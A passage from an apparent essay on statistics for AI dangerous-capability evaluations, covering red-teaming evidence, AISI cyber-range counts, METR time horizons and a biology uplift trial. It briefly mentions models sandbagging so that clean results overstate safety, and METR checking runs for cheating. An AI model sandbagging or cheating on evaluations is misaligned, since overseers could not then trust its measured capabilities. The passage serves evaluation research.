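Testing many capabilities also increases the chance of wrongly ruling one out. If a model is exactly at the threshold on 20 capabilities, and evaluators test each with a 5% allowance for error, they have a 64% chance of wrongly ruling out at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowance by the number of tests, giving 0.25% each. The rule of three then becomes a rule of six, so each test needs about twice as many failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a Simes correction, a less strict method that sorts the results and holds only the strongest result to the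 full Bonferroni standard.

Evaluators need a correction when they publish a list of the individual capabilities they have ruled out. They don't need one if their only claim is that all 20 capabilities are below the threshold and they make it only if every test passes, because the chance of making that claim wrongly is already at most 5%.

### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation is for red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers out of a model, but the same arithmetic applies to successes on a dangerous task. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model gives harmful answers at some elevated rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the clean result is under the lower rate than under the higher one.

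The answer depends heavily on how common the harm is. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean run is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, and a model at the elevated rate would pass 59% of the time.

To shift the odds tenfold, evaluators need 458 clean prompts for an elevated rate of 1%, 4,602 for 0.1% and 46,049 for 0.01%. Even 100,000 clean independent trials, which Kaur gives as an example of a practical ceiling, would not shift the odds by a factor of two for a rate below about one in 72,000. Kaur recommends that evaluators who suspect a harm is this rare rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. These figures compare the elevated rate with half that rate. Comparing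 it with zero instead roughly halves the number of prompts needed.

How far the odds must shift depends on the stakes. If a regulator considers both hypotheses equally likely and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds have to shift a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur uses these results to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. I think Kaur is broadly right about common harms, but one of the supporting comparisons is easy to misread.

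Kaur calculates that if the elevated rate is 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. But a single harmful answer also favours the lower rate of 0.5%, which predicts between two and three harmful answers, while a 1% rate predicts about five. A single harmful answer favours the elevated rate only if that rate is below about 0.27%. Between about 0.13% and 0.27%, a clean run is still the stronger evidence, and below that range the harmful answer is stronger.

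A more demanding test can provide substantial evidence from few trials. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable increase ninefold. Getting the same increase from a fixed benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts at a 0.1% rate. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure increases the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

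To measure the first of these rates, evaluators need a positive control, which is a model already known to have the capability. They run the same test on it and report how often the test detects the capability. Kaur warns that this rate overstates the value of a clean result if the model under test is sandbagging.

### Attempts that share a task

The formulas so far assume independent attempts, but evaluators often run the same task several times or write many versions of one prompt. A model that lacks a skill will tend to fail every version that needs it. If evaluators treat these failures as independent, their interval will be too narrow.

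The table shows how much correlation between attempts at the same task can matter when all ten attempts at each of ten tasks fail. It gives the upper bound on the average success rate under a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task. A correlation of 0 means that repeating a task is as informative as trying a new one, and 1 means that every attempt at a task has the same result.

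| Correlation between attempts at the same task | 95% upper bound after 100 failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 26% |

In the last row, the 100 attempts are worth no more than ten.

A common shortcut is to divide the number of attempts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 100 attempts give about as much precision as 53 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and advises against putting the reduced number into the exact formula for the bound.

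If every attempt fails, evaluators can't estimate the correlation from the test, because the results don't vary. They can use an estimate from a similar model that sometimes succeeded, or report the bound for several plausible correlations, as in the table.

Developers also have to say what they counted. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters to them is unknown. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator.

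### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

AISI has built an open-source tool, optstop, for deciding during an evaluation when to stop collecting data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it works. The tool tracks the width of a credible interval both for repeated attempts at one task and for a whole group of tasks. For the group, it uses a hierarchical model, which combines information across tasks while letting their success rates differ, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten separate tasks.

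Sampling stops when the interval is narrower than a limit the evaluators chose, or when more data no longer narrows it. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its planned end. Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare. In Pilditch's tests, evaluators could stop once the interval was five percentage points wide, so an interval from 0% to 5% would qualify. With a flat prior and independent attempts, about 80 failures in a row would produce that interval, yet a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. To guard against this, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%. By the same simple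 calculation, evaluators would then need more than 400 failures in a row to stop.

The nine main tests did not trigger this safeguard, because their lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch validated it separately. The large savings also came from designs with ten attempts at each of some 200 tasks, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that smaller evaluations may save less. An evaluator with only ten expensive runs has few to cut. AISI suggests first using optstop in "shadow mode", in which the full evaluation runs as planned and optstop only reports where it would have stopped.

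### AISI's cyber ranges

Evaluations on AISI's cyber ranges have few runs because each run is long and expensive. The table shows results from three ranges, with two-sided 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
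| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The result for the earlier checkpoint comes from a news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and AISI published the next three results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The count doubled from 3 to 6, but two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5's count also varied. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from the news site dig.watch, gave it as 2 of 10 on The Last Ones. The difference of one run could easily be chance.

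Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved when AISI tested the newer checkpoint. The three successes prove that this checkpoint can complete the range, but earlier models may also have been able to. A model with a 10% success rate would fail ten runs in a row about a third of the time. "No model has solved it" is therefore weak evidence that models can't, unless the evaluators also give the number of runs.

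Reporting partial progress can make a series of failures more informative, because two models that both score 0 out of 10 may have stopped at very different points. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI plots the average number each model completes against the tokens it has used. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and thought performance would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models.

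Constantin (2026) reported much less ambiguous December counts for Zero Energy in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. Even if it had only three runs, chance alone would produce such a clean split between it and GPT-6.2 Astra only once in 455 times.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is reasonable, but readers need to know about it because counting it as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval from 72% to 62%. The five hours in Constantin's headline and the accompanying $50 cost come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The model's median was 15.4 hours and $168. At $168 each, 50 attempts would cost about $8,400.

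All 23 completed runs by the two Astra models were on the same simulated network. The intervals describe how often these models would solve Zero Energy again. Another 100 runs would narrow the intervals but would not show how the models would do on a different network.

The Astra runs also serve as a positive control for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's failures are strong evidence that it was well short of the level of those runs in this set-up, but much weaker evidence that it could never succeed. The one-sided upper bound on its success rate is 22% if it had 12 runs and 63% if it had only three. AISI noted that Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompting, and neither bound accounts for that possibility.

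## Reporting a score near the top of the test's range

A test can also be too easy for the model. If it solves most of the hardest tasks, evaluators know that it is capable but can't tell how capable, and the upper end of their interval rises sharply. Evaluators call this saturation. METR's time horizon measurements reached this point in early 2026.

### From tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using about 170 tasks. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228, in about 80 families of similar tasks.

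METR first needs a human time for every task. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of 2 and 8 hours give a task length of 4 hours, where an ordinary average would give 5. METR couldn't get usable times for every task, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the task lengths come from an expert's judgement.

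The model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. METR checks the runs for cheating and for token budgets that were too small, and marks each run as a pass or a fail. It fits this curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

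A 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of passing every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calculates its intervals with a three-stage bootstrap. A computer draws 80 families at random from the 80 in the suite, putting each one back before the next draw, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then refits the curve to get a horizon. The interval is the middle 95% of the horizons from thousands of repetitions.

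The families and tasks affect the interval's width far more than the attempts do. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by model and task, and found that in 83% of the groups the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, that would have happened in only about 60% of the groups. Running the same tasks more often would therefore barely narrow the interval.

### Why the upper end stretches

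METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. The upper end of the interval, 20 hours 25 minutes, was 4.2 times the estimate, while the estimate was 2.7 times the lower end. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite and raised the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, which brought the upper ends considerably closer to the estimates.

Three weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and the problem returned. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was 5.5 times the estimate, even with more than twice as many long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally.

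Part of the reason is that the fitted curve is very shallow. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. On a curve that passes through that point and the 50% horizon of about 12 hours, predicted success falls only from 56% on an 8-hour task to 37% on a 30-hour task, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. So a small error in the success rate produces a large error in the horizon. If the model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, the same slope would put its 50% horizon at about 24 hours, and if it were 40%, at about 6 hours.

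The suite also has too few tasks that the model fails. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Failures on long tasks pull the right-hand side of the curve down, and a bootstrap sample can easily leave many of them out.

Suppose that all of a model's failures on long tasks came from three of the 80 families. The first stage of the bootstrap would leave out all three in 4.7% of samples. The highest 2.5% of the horizons set the upper end of the interval, so that end would probably come from samples in which the model had no failures on long tasks. The slope on shorter tasks would then determine where the curve crossed 50%, perhaps at a length far beyond any task in the suite. If the failures were spread across ten families, only 0.002% of samples would leave them all out.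 The lower end is steadier because the suite has plenty of short and medium tasks.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

### A threshold of 40 hours

Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours is well below that threshold, but its error bar extends to 66 hours, well above it.

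Treating the upper half of the interval as half of a lognormal distribution with its median at 12 hours can give a rough chance of crossing the threshold. The upper end, 66 hours, is then 1.96 standard deviations above the median on a logarithmic scale, so the standard deviation is ln(66/12)/1.96, or 0.87. The 40-hour threshold is ln(40/12) = 1.20 above the median, or 1.38 standard deviations, so the chance of crossing it is about 8%.

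If the interval had been a factor of two each way, from 6 to 24 hours, the standard deviation would have been 0.35. The threshold would then have been 3.4 standard deviations away, with about a 0.03% chance of crossing it. The estimate is 12 hours in both cases, but the chance differs by a factor of about 250, and a report that gives only "about 12 hours" omits that difference.

The 8% depends heavily on how the lognormal is fitted. Taking the spread from the lower half of the interval, which is much narrower, gives 0.2%. Fitting one lognormal to both ends requires moving the median up to 18.7 hours, and gives 12%. METR publishes its code and data, so an evaluator could skip the lognormal and count the share of bootstrap horizons above 40 hours.

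Even that share would not strictly be the probability that the true horizon is above 40 hours, because a bootstrap shows how much the estimate would vary if METR had drawn a different set of similar tasks. METR explains the lower end of its interval for Opus 4.5 this way, saying that random resampling of the tasks would give a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes only 2.5% of the time. Turning this into a probability for the true horizon requires a prior, and the choice of prior can change the result a lot.

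Suppose an evaluator had expected about 8 hours for Opus 4.6, based on earlier models, and was 95% sure that the true value was within a factor of three of that. Combining this expectation with the lognormal reading of the test gives a 0.08% chance of crossing. An evaluator who had expected 20 hours, with the same margin, would get 3.7%.

A more basic reason for caution about any of these percentages is that the threshold is longer than every task in the suite, and resampling can't add longer tasks. All the horizons above 30 hours come from extending the curve past the data.

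### Errors outside the interval

The bootstrap keeps the shape of the curve and the human times fixed, so the interval doesn't account for errors in either. The table shows how several changes to the analysis would affect Opus 4.6's horizon. The last column uses the lognormal calculation with the standard deviation held at 0.87.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | New horizon | Chance of crossing 40 hours |
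|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 12 hours | 8% |
| A different curve | down by up to 35% | 7.8 hours or more | 3% or more |
| Private tasks only | down 40% | 7.2 hours | 2% |
| Counting failed human attempts | up 28% to 47% | 15 to 18 hours | 14% to 17% |

The first two changes come from METR's March review. Occasional failures on very short tasks flatten the standard curve and push the 50% horizon up, so METR tried about ten other curves and tested how well many of them predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model.

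Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop on private tasks came from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which it did unusually well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the task information, although the drop looks like what such training would produce. The bootstrap already tries to capture uncertainty about the choice of tasks, so widening the interval for this drop would count much of that uncertainty twice.

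Counting failed human attempts, by contrast, raises the estimated time horizon. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes a person of that skill longer than six hours, but METR's geometric mean uses only the successful times. METR left out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included them and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If many of the failures really were unrelated to difficulty, the right correction is smaller.

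ErnestScribbler also estimated how uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons. Random errors widen the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours, and its chance of crossing the 40-hour threshold could be anywhere from 1% to 33%.

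Each change in the table leaves the estimate inside the published interval, but combined changes can move it outside. When METR used only private tasks and also corrected for noise in the task lengths, it got estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon from four different curves, ranging from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes. Two of the four fall just below the published interval's lower bound of 5 hours 18 minutes. METR warns against relying on these figures because the noise correction is very uncertain.

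A mistake can have a similar effect. Until 3 March, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had a smaller effect on those of earlier models, which were further from the top of the test's range.

The rate of progress is much better established than any one model's horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect it. The doubling time could change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. Comparisons between two models are also somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models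 tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

### Cut-off charts and lower limits

A chart can cut off the long upper end of an interval. If the vertical axis of a time horizon chart stopped at 24 hours, the bar for Opus 4.6 would run from 5.3 hours to the top of the chart, with the estimate near the middle, and the measurement would look fairly precise. The chart would omit the 40-hour threshold and the rest of the interval, from 24 to 66 hours, which holds about a fifth of the probability in the lognormal reading.

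If the axis cuts off an error bar, the chart needs an arrow on that bar or the upper figure written beside it, because readers otherwise can't tell that the bar continues past the frame. Cutting the axis is defensible, since the suite can't support a reading of 66 hours and a tall bar makes that number look more precise than it is.

METR's 16-hour notice was in effect a warning not to rely on any single figure above that level. The data still support a lower limit, which has to come from the lower end of the interval. For Opus 4.6, that is a horizon of at least 5.3 hours, with 97.5% confidence that accounts only for sampling error. If another model had an estimate of 20 hours and an interval starting at 9, the evaluators could report "at least 9 hours" but not "at least 16".

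Opus 4.6's lower limit of 5 hours is enough to conclude that the model exceeds a 4-hour threshold, but not to determine whether it exceeds a 40-hour one. Readers may remember "at least 5 hours" as "about 5 hours", so the write-up should add that the model scored near the top of the test's range.

Evaluators can instead report a horizon at a higher success rate, which falls within the range of tasks the suite covers well. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, for example, is a little over an hour, far below the top of the test's range. However, fitting other reasonable curves raises the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. The 80% horizon is also less relevant to threats where an attacker can easily retry, since the attacker doesn't need a model that succeeds four times out of five.

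A chart can also mislead when models are missing from it. METR's page at one point listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity and says its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, so the model with the highest point on the chart may not be the strongest one available.

### The November update

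The obvious remedy for a saturated test is to add harder tasks. METR did this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which presents new evidence on the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Its full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure", referring to these capabilities. Two weeks earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had assessed the speed-up directly at one company.

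According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite has more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but the scores had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

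Longer tasks constrain the upper end of the curve better, but it is hard to measure how long humans take to complete them. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on one task is expensive, and METR already lacked timed attempts for most of the longer tasks in its old suite. If the lengths of the new tasks are mainly estimates, the bootstrap interval could narrow while the error it doesn't account for grows.

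Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI models rises with the time it takes people, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A straight line was roughly right overall, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. For some models with horizons in or near the flat stretch, their estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

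Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line relating difficulty to human time continues beyond 30 hours. If difficulty were flat between 30 and 100 hours, a slight improvement could raise a model's horizon from 30 hours to 100, and a 40-hour threshold would separate models with nearly equal abilities. If difficulty rose steeply there, a model could improve a great deal with little change in its horizon. They suggest publishing a plot of difficulty against human time next to the horizons, so that readers can see which case applies.

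It's also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. Cotra notes that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, while a month-long software project usually splits into parts. A model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing them up, though Cotra doubts this would work completely. In March, Cotra guessed that models would pass 100 hours on the kind of software task METR uses by the end of the year, if horizons that long can be measured.

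People who need a number for the newest models may extrapolate instead. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined horizons at 80% success that commentators had inferred from a different capability index, and compared them with figures for real work inside two AI companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap probably reflects the difference between tidy test tasks and messy real work, which METR has always acknowledged. But a factor of 33 is far larger than the ratio of the top of Opus 4.6's interval to its estimate. If a chart shows an inferred horizon without an interval or a label, readers can't distinguish it from a measured one.

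## Reporting a human trial that found no significant difference

An uplift study measures what people can do with a model, unlike time horizons and cyber ranges, which measure what the model can do by itself. Its result may be imprecise because hardly anyone in either group succeeds, as happened in the laboratory trial of 153 people that the CSIS primer describes.

### The trial and its main result

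*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The AI group had access to the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants in both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with almost no instructions.

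The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which together represented producing a virus from genetic material. The tasks used low-risk substitutes, and the staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The P value of 0.759 isn't the probability that the models made no difference; it means that if they made none, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time.

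Active Site noted that one or two lucky participants could change the result. With two more successes in the group with access to models, the risk ratio would have been 1.18.

### Why 153 people were too few

Hong and colleagues chose the sample size by assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of a significant result (90% power). They would have seen about 14 successes in the internet-only group and 31 in the model group, but they saw five and four.

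They recalculated the power afterwards, using the internet group's observed success rate. It was about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. (Odds are successes per failure, so doubling them would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%.) With five successes in the internet group, the other group would have needed 13 to reach significance. With 12, its success rate would have been nearly two and a half times the internet group's, but the write-up would still have had to report no significant difference.

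A non-significant result is much less informative when the trial has low power. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the models double the odds of success and that they do nothing. A non-significant result from a trial with 90% power should lower the reader's probability of a doubling from 50% to about 10%. With 36% power, it should lower that probability only to about 40%. The researchers would have needed about 440 people in each group to get 90% power for a doubling of the odds from this baseline.

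Whether a trial is underpowered depends on the size of the effect to be detected. If models had made success five times as likely, raising the rate from 6.6% to 33%, this trial would have had about a 99% chance of detecting the increase.

### The pooled estimate

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks in the study, including a warm-up exercise and a measurement task. The model allowed for differences in skill between participants and assumed that AI's effects on the five tasks were related but not identical. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35).

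This analysis was post hoc: the researchers had not planned it before seeing the results. They fitted four models, chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fit, and found that the others gave broadly similar pooled estimates. That is reassuring, but a post hoc estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding of this one. Most of the successes were also on the easier tasks, so the estimate may provide little information about the hardest ones.

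The upper end of 2.62 matches that of the main result's interval by coincidence. The 2.62 is for a typical task and depends on a prior and a statistical model, while the main result's interval comes directly from the nine people who finished.

Participants with models also had a higher completion rate than those without on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than the same result on 22 independent steps would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones.

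### What a writer can truthfully say

| Sentence | Is it true? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no significant difference." | Yes | How large an effect the trial could have missed |
| "Fewer people succeeded with models than without." | Yes, among these participants | The gap is about one person |
| "We can't exclude a benefit of up to about 2.6 times." | Yes, at 95% confidence | The counts fit no benefit better |
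| "Models probably helped a little." | Yes, if the post hoc model is right | The researchers planned the analysis after seeing the results |
| "The trial excludes a fivefold benefit." | Yes, at 95% confidence | Nobody chose that limit in advance |
| "Models gave novices no uplift." | Unproven | |

The first and third sentences describe the same result, but one sounds reassuring and the other sounds like a warning. Readers need both, along with the counts. Many people infer the last sentence directly from the first, a mistake that readers of medical trials also make.

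Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" the share of novices who completed complex laboratory work, though people with models performed modestly better. They didn't define "substantially". The data support the first claim if the word means a fivefold increase, but not if it means a doubling, because the interval extends to 2.62. "We did not detect a substantial increase" would have been accurate in either case.

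The researchers' claim that access to models "did improve" performance at growing cells, one of the three core tasks, is too strong. Among everyone they randomised, 68.8% of people with models succeeded at this task and 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). The difference was significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions, and the researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks. A real benefit is still plausible, because people with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

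Active Site's public summary describes its confidence intervals as wide and gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 times for the uplift to an average novice. That range comes from the Bayesian model, but it appears directly after the raw success rates of 5% and 7%. A reader could easily mistake it for the interval around the raw comparison, which is much wider.

### How readers took it

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote on METR's website that the result surprised most domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Several people revised their estimates of current risk "somewhat downwards". Righetti also thought the result suggested that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but warned that such trials may understate what models can do in the real world. One possible reason is that many participants are slow to learn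 how to use the models well. For example, 40% never uploaded an image, though Righetti thought more data was needed to know whether uploading images helps.

Forum posts about the trial led with the lack of a significant difference. One concluded that any uplift for novices was too small to be dangerous, although the trial had no threshold for dangerous uplift. Another warned against confusing "not much novice uplift" with "not much risk".

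The best record of how opinions changed comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with models. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

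The forecasters also estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, and there was no comparison group, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

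### Whether a downward revision was justified

I think the trial justified a modest downward update for anyone who had expected a large effect. The clearest evidence is the success rate among people with models, which had a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, well below the median forecast of 27%. Novices without models also did worse than most forecasters expected, which is mildly reassuring in itself.

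The evidence against a large uplift is much stronger than the evidence against a moderate one. With the baseline success rate fitted separately under each hypothesis, the observed counts are about 2.6 times as probable if models have no effect as if they double the success rate, and about 39 times as probable as if they multiply it by five. A reader who had considered all three equally likely would now give them probabilities of about 71%, 27% and 2%, which lowers the expected multiplier from 2.7 to about 1.3.

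A reader who was already 90% sure of no effect had very little to revise, so the 30 forecasters who didn't change their estimates may have been as reasonable as the 26 who did. Forecasters had little reason to revise their estimates for experts using AI, or for later models, because the trial tested neither.

The forecasters may have become too confident about the next trial. Their median forecast for the success rate with models was 7% if the researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and the middle half of their answers ran only from 6% to 7.5%. That range shows how closely they agreed, but the trial's estimate of the 2025 rate was much less precise.

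### Fixing the smallest uplift that matters

Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial, which starts from the assumption that models give no uplift and tests for strong evidence against it. A trial that is too small usually fails to reject that assumption, so weak tests tend to produce results that sound safe.

Someone who wants to claim safety should start by assuming that the dangerous capability is present, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do when they test whether a capability is absent. Before the trial, the evaluators choose a margin, the smallest uplift that would matter, and claim safety only if the whole interval lies below it. Under this rule, a small trial usually won't support a safety claim, but that isn't evidence of danger.

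In a medical non-inferiority trial, researchers try to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. In an equivalence trial, they set an upper and a lower margin and try to show that the effect lies between them, usually with two one-sided tests. For uplift, only the upper margin matters, because a model that makes attackers less competent isn't a safety problem.

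*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests in place of claims of "no significant difference". It also recommends planning for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift.

For the Active Site trial, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the risk ratio is about 2.2. If the researchers had set a margin of 3 or 5 in advance, they could have ruled out an uplift that large, but with a margin of 2 they would have narrowly failed to. Choosing the margin now would defeat the purpose, because anyone can pick one that the result satisfies.

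The choice between a ratio and a difference matters too. Hong and colleagues had planned for success to rise by 21.6 percentage points, or 2.1-fold. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, which excludes the planned rise. The interval for the ratio doesn't exclude it, because the baseline was much lower than planned. A writer could truthfully report either that the trial excluded the expected effect or that it didn't.

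Ratios are also unstable when few people succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest treating an infinite ratio, where people succeed only with the model, as a warning that the model gives people an entirely new ability. But the ratio would also be infinite if one of 77 people succeeded with the model and none of 76 succeeded without it, which could easily happen by chance.

A margin should be based on a judgement about harm. A fivefold margin is generous, since a model that quadrupled the success rate would fall within it. Parry and colleagues provide a rough way to relate success rates to risk. When they asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Someone who considers a doubling of that risk unacceptable should therefore choose a margin below five.

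Vaccaro and colleagues advise against strict corrections for multiple tests because, in a superiority trial, they can hide real uplift. But when evaluators are trying to rule out uplift on many tasks, the same corrections guard against false reassurance.

### Novices working at a computer

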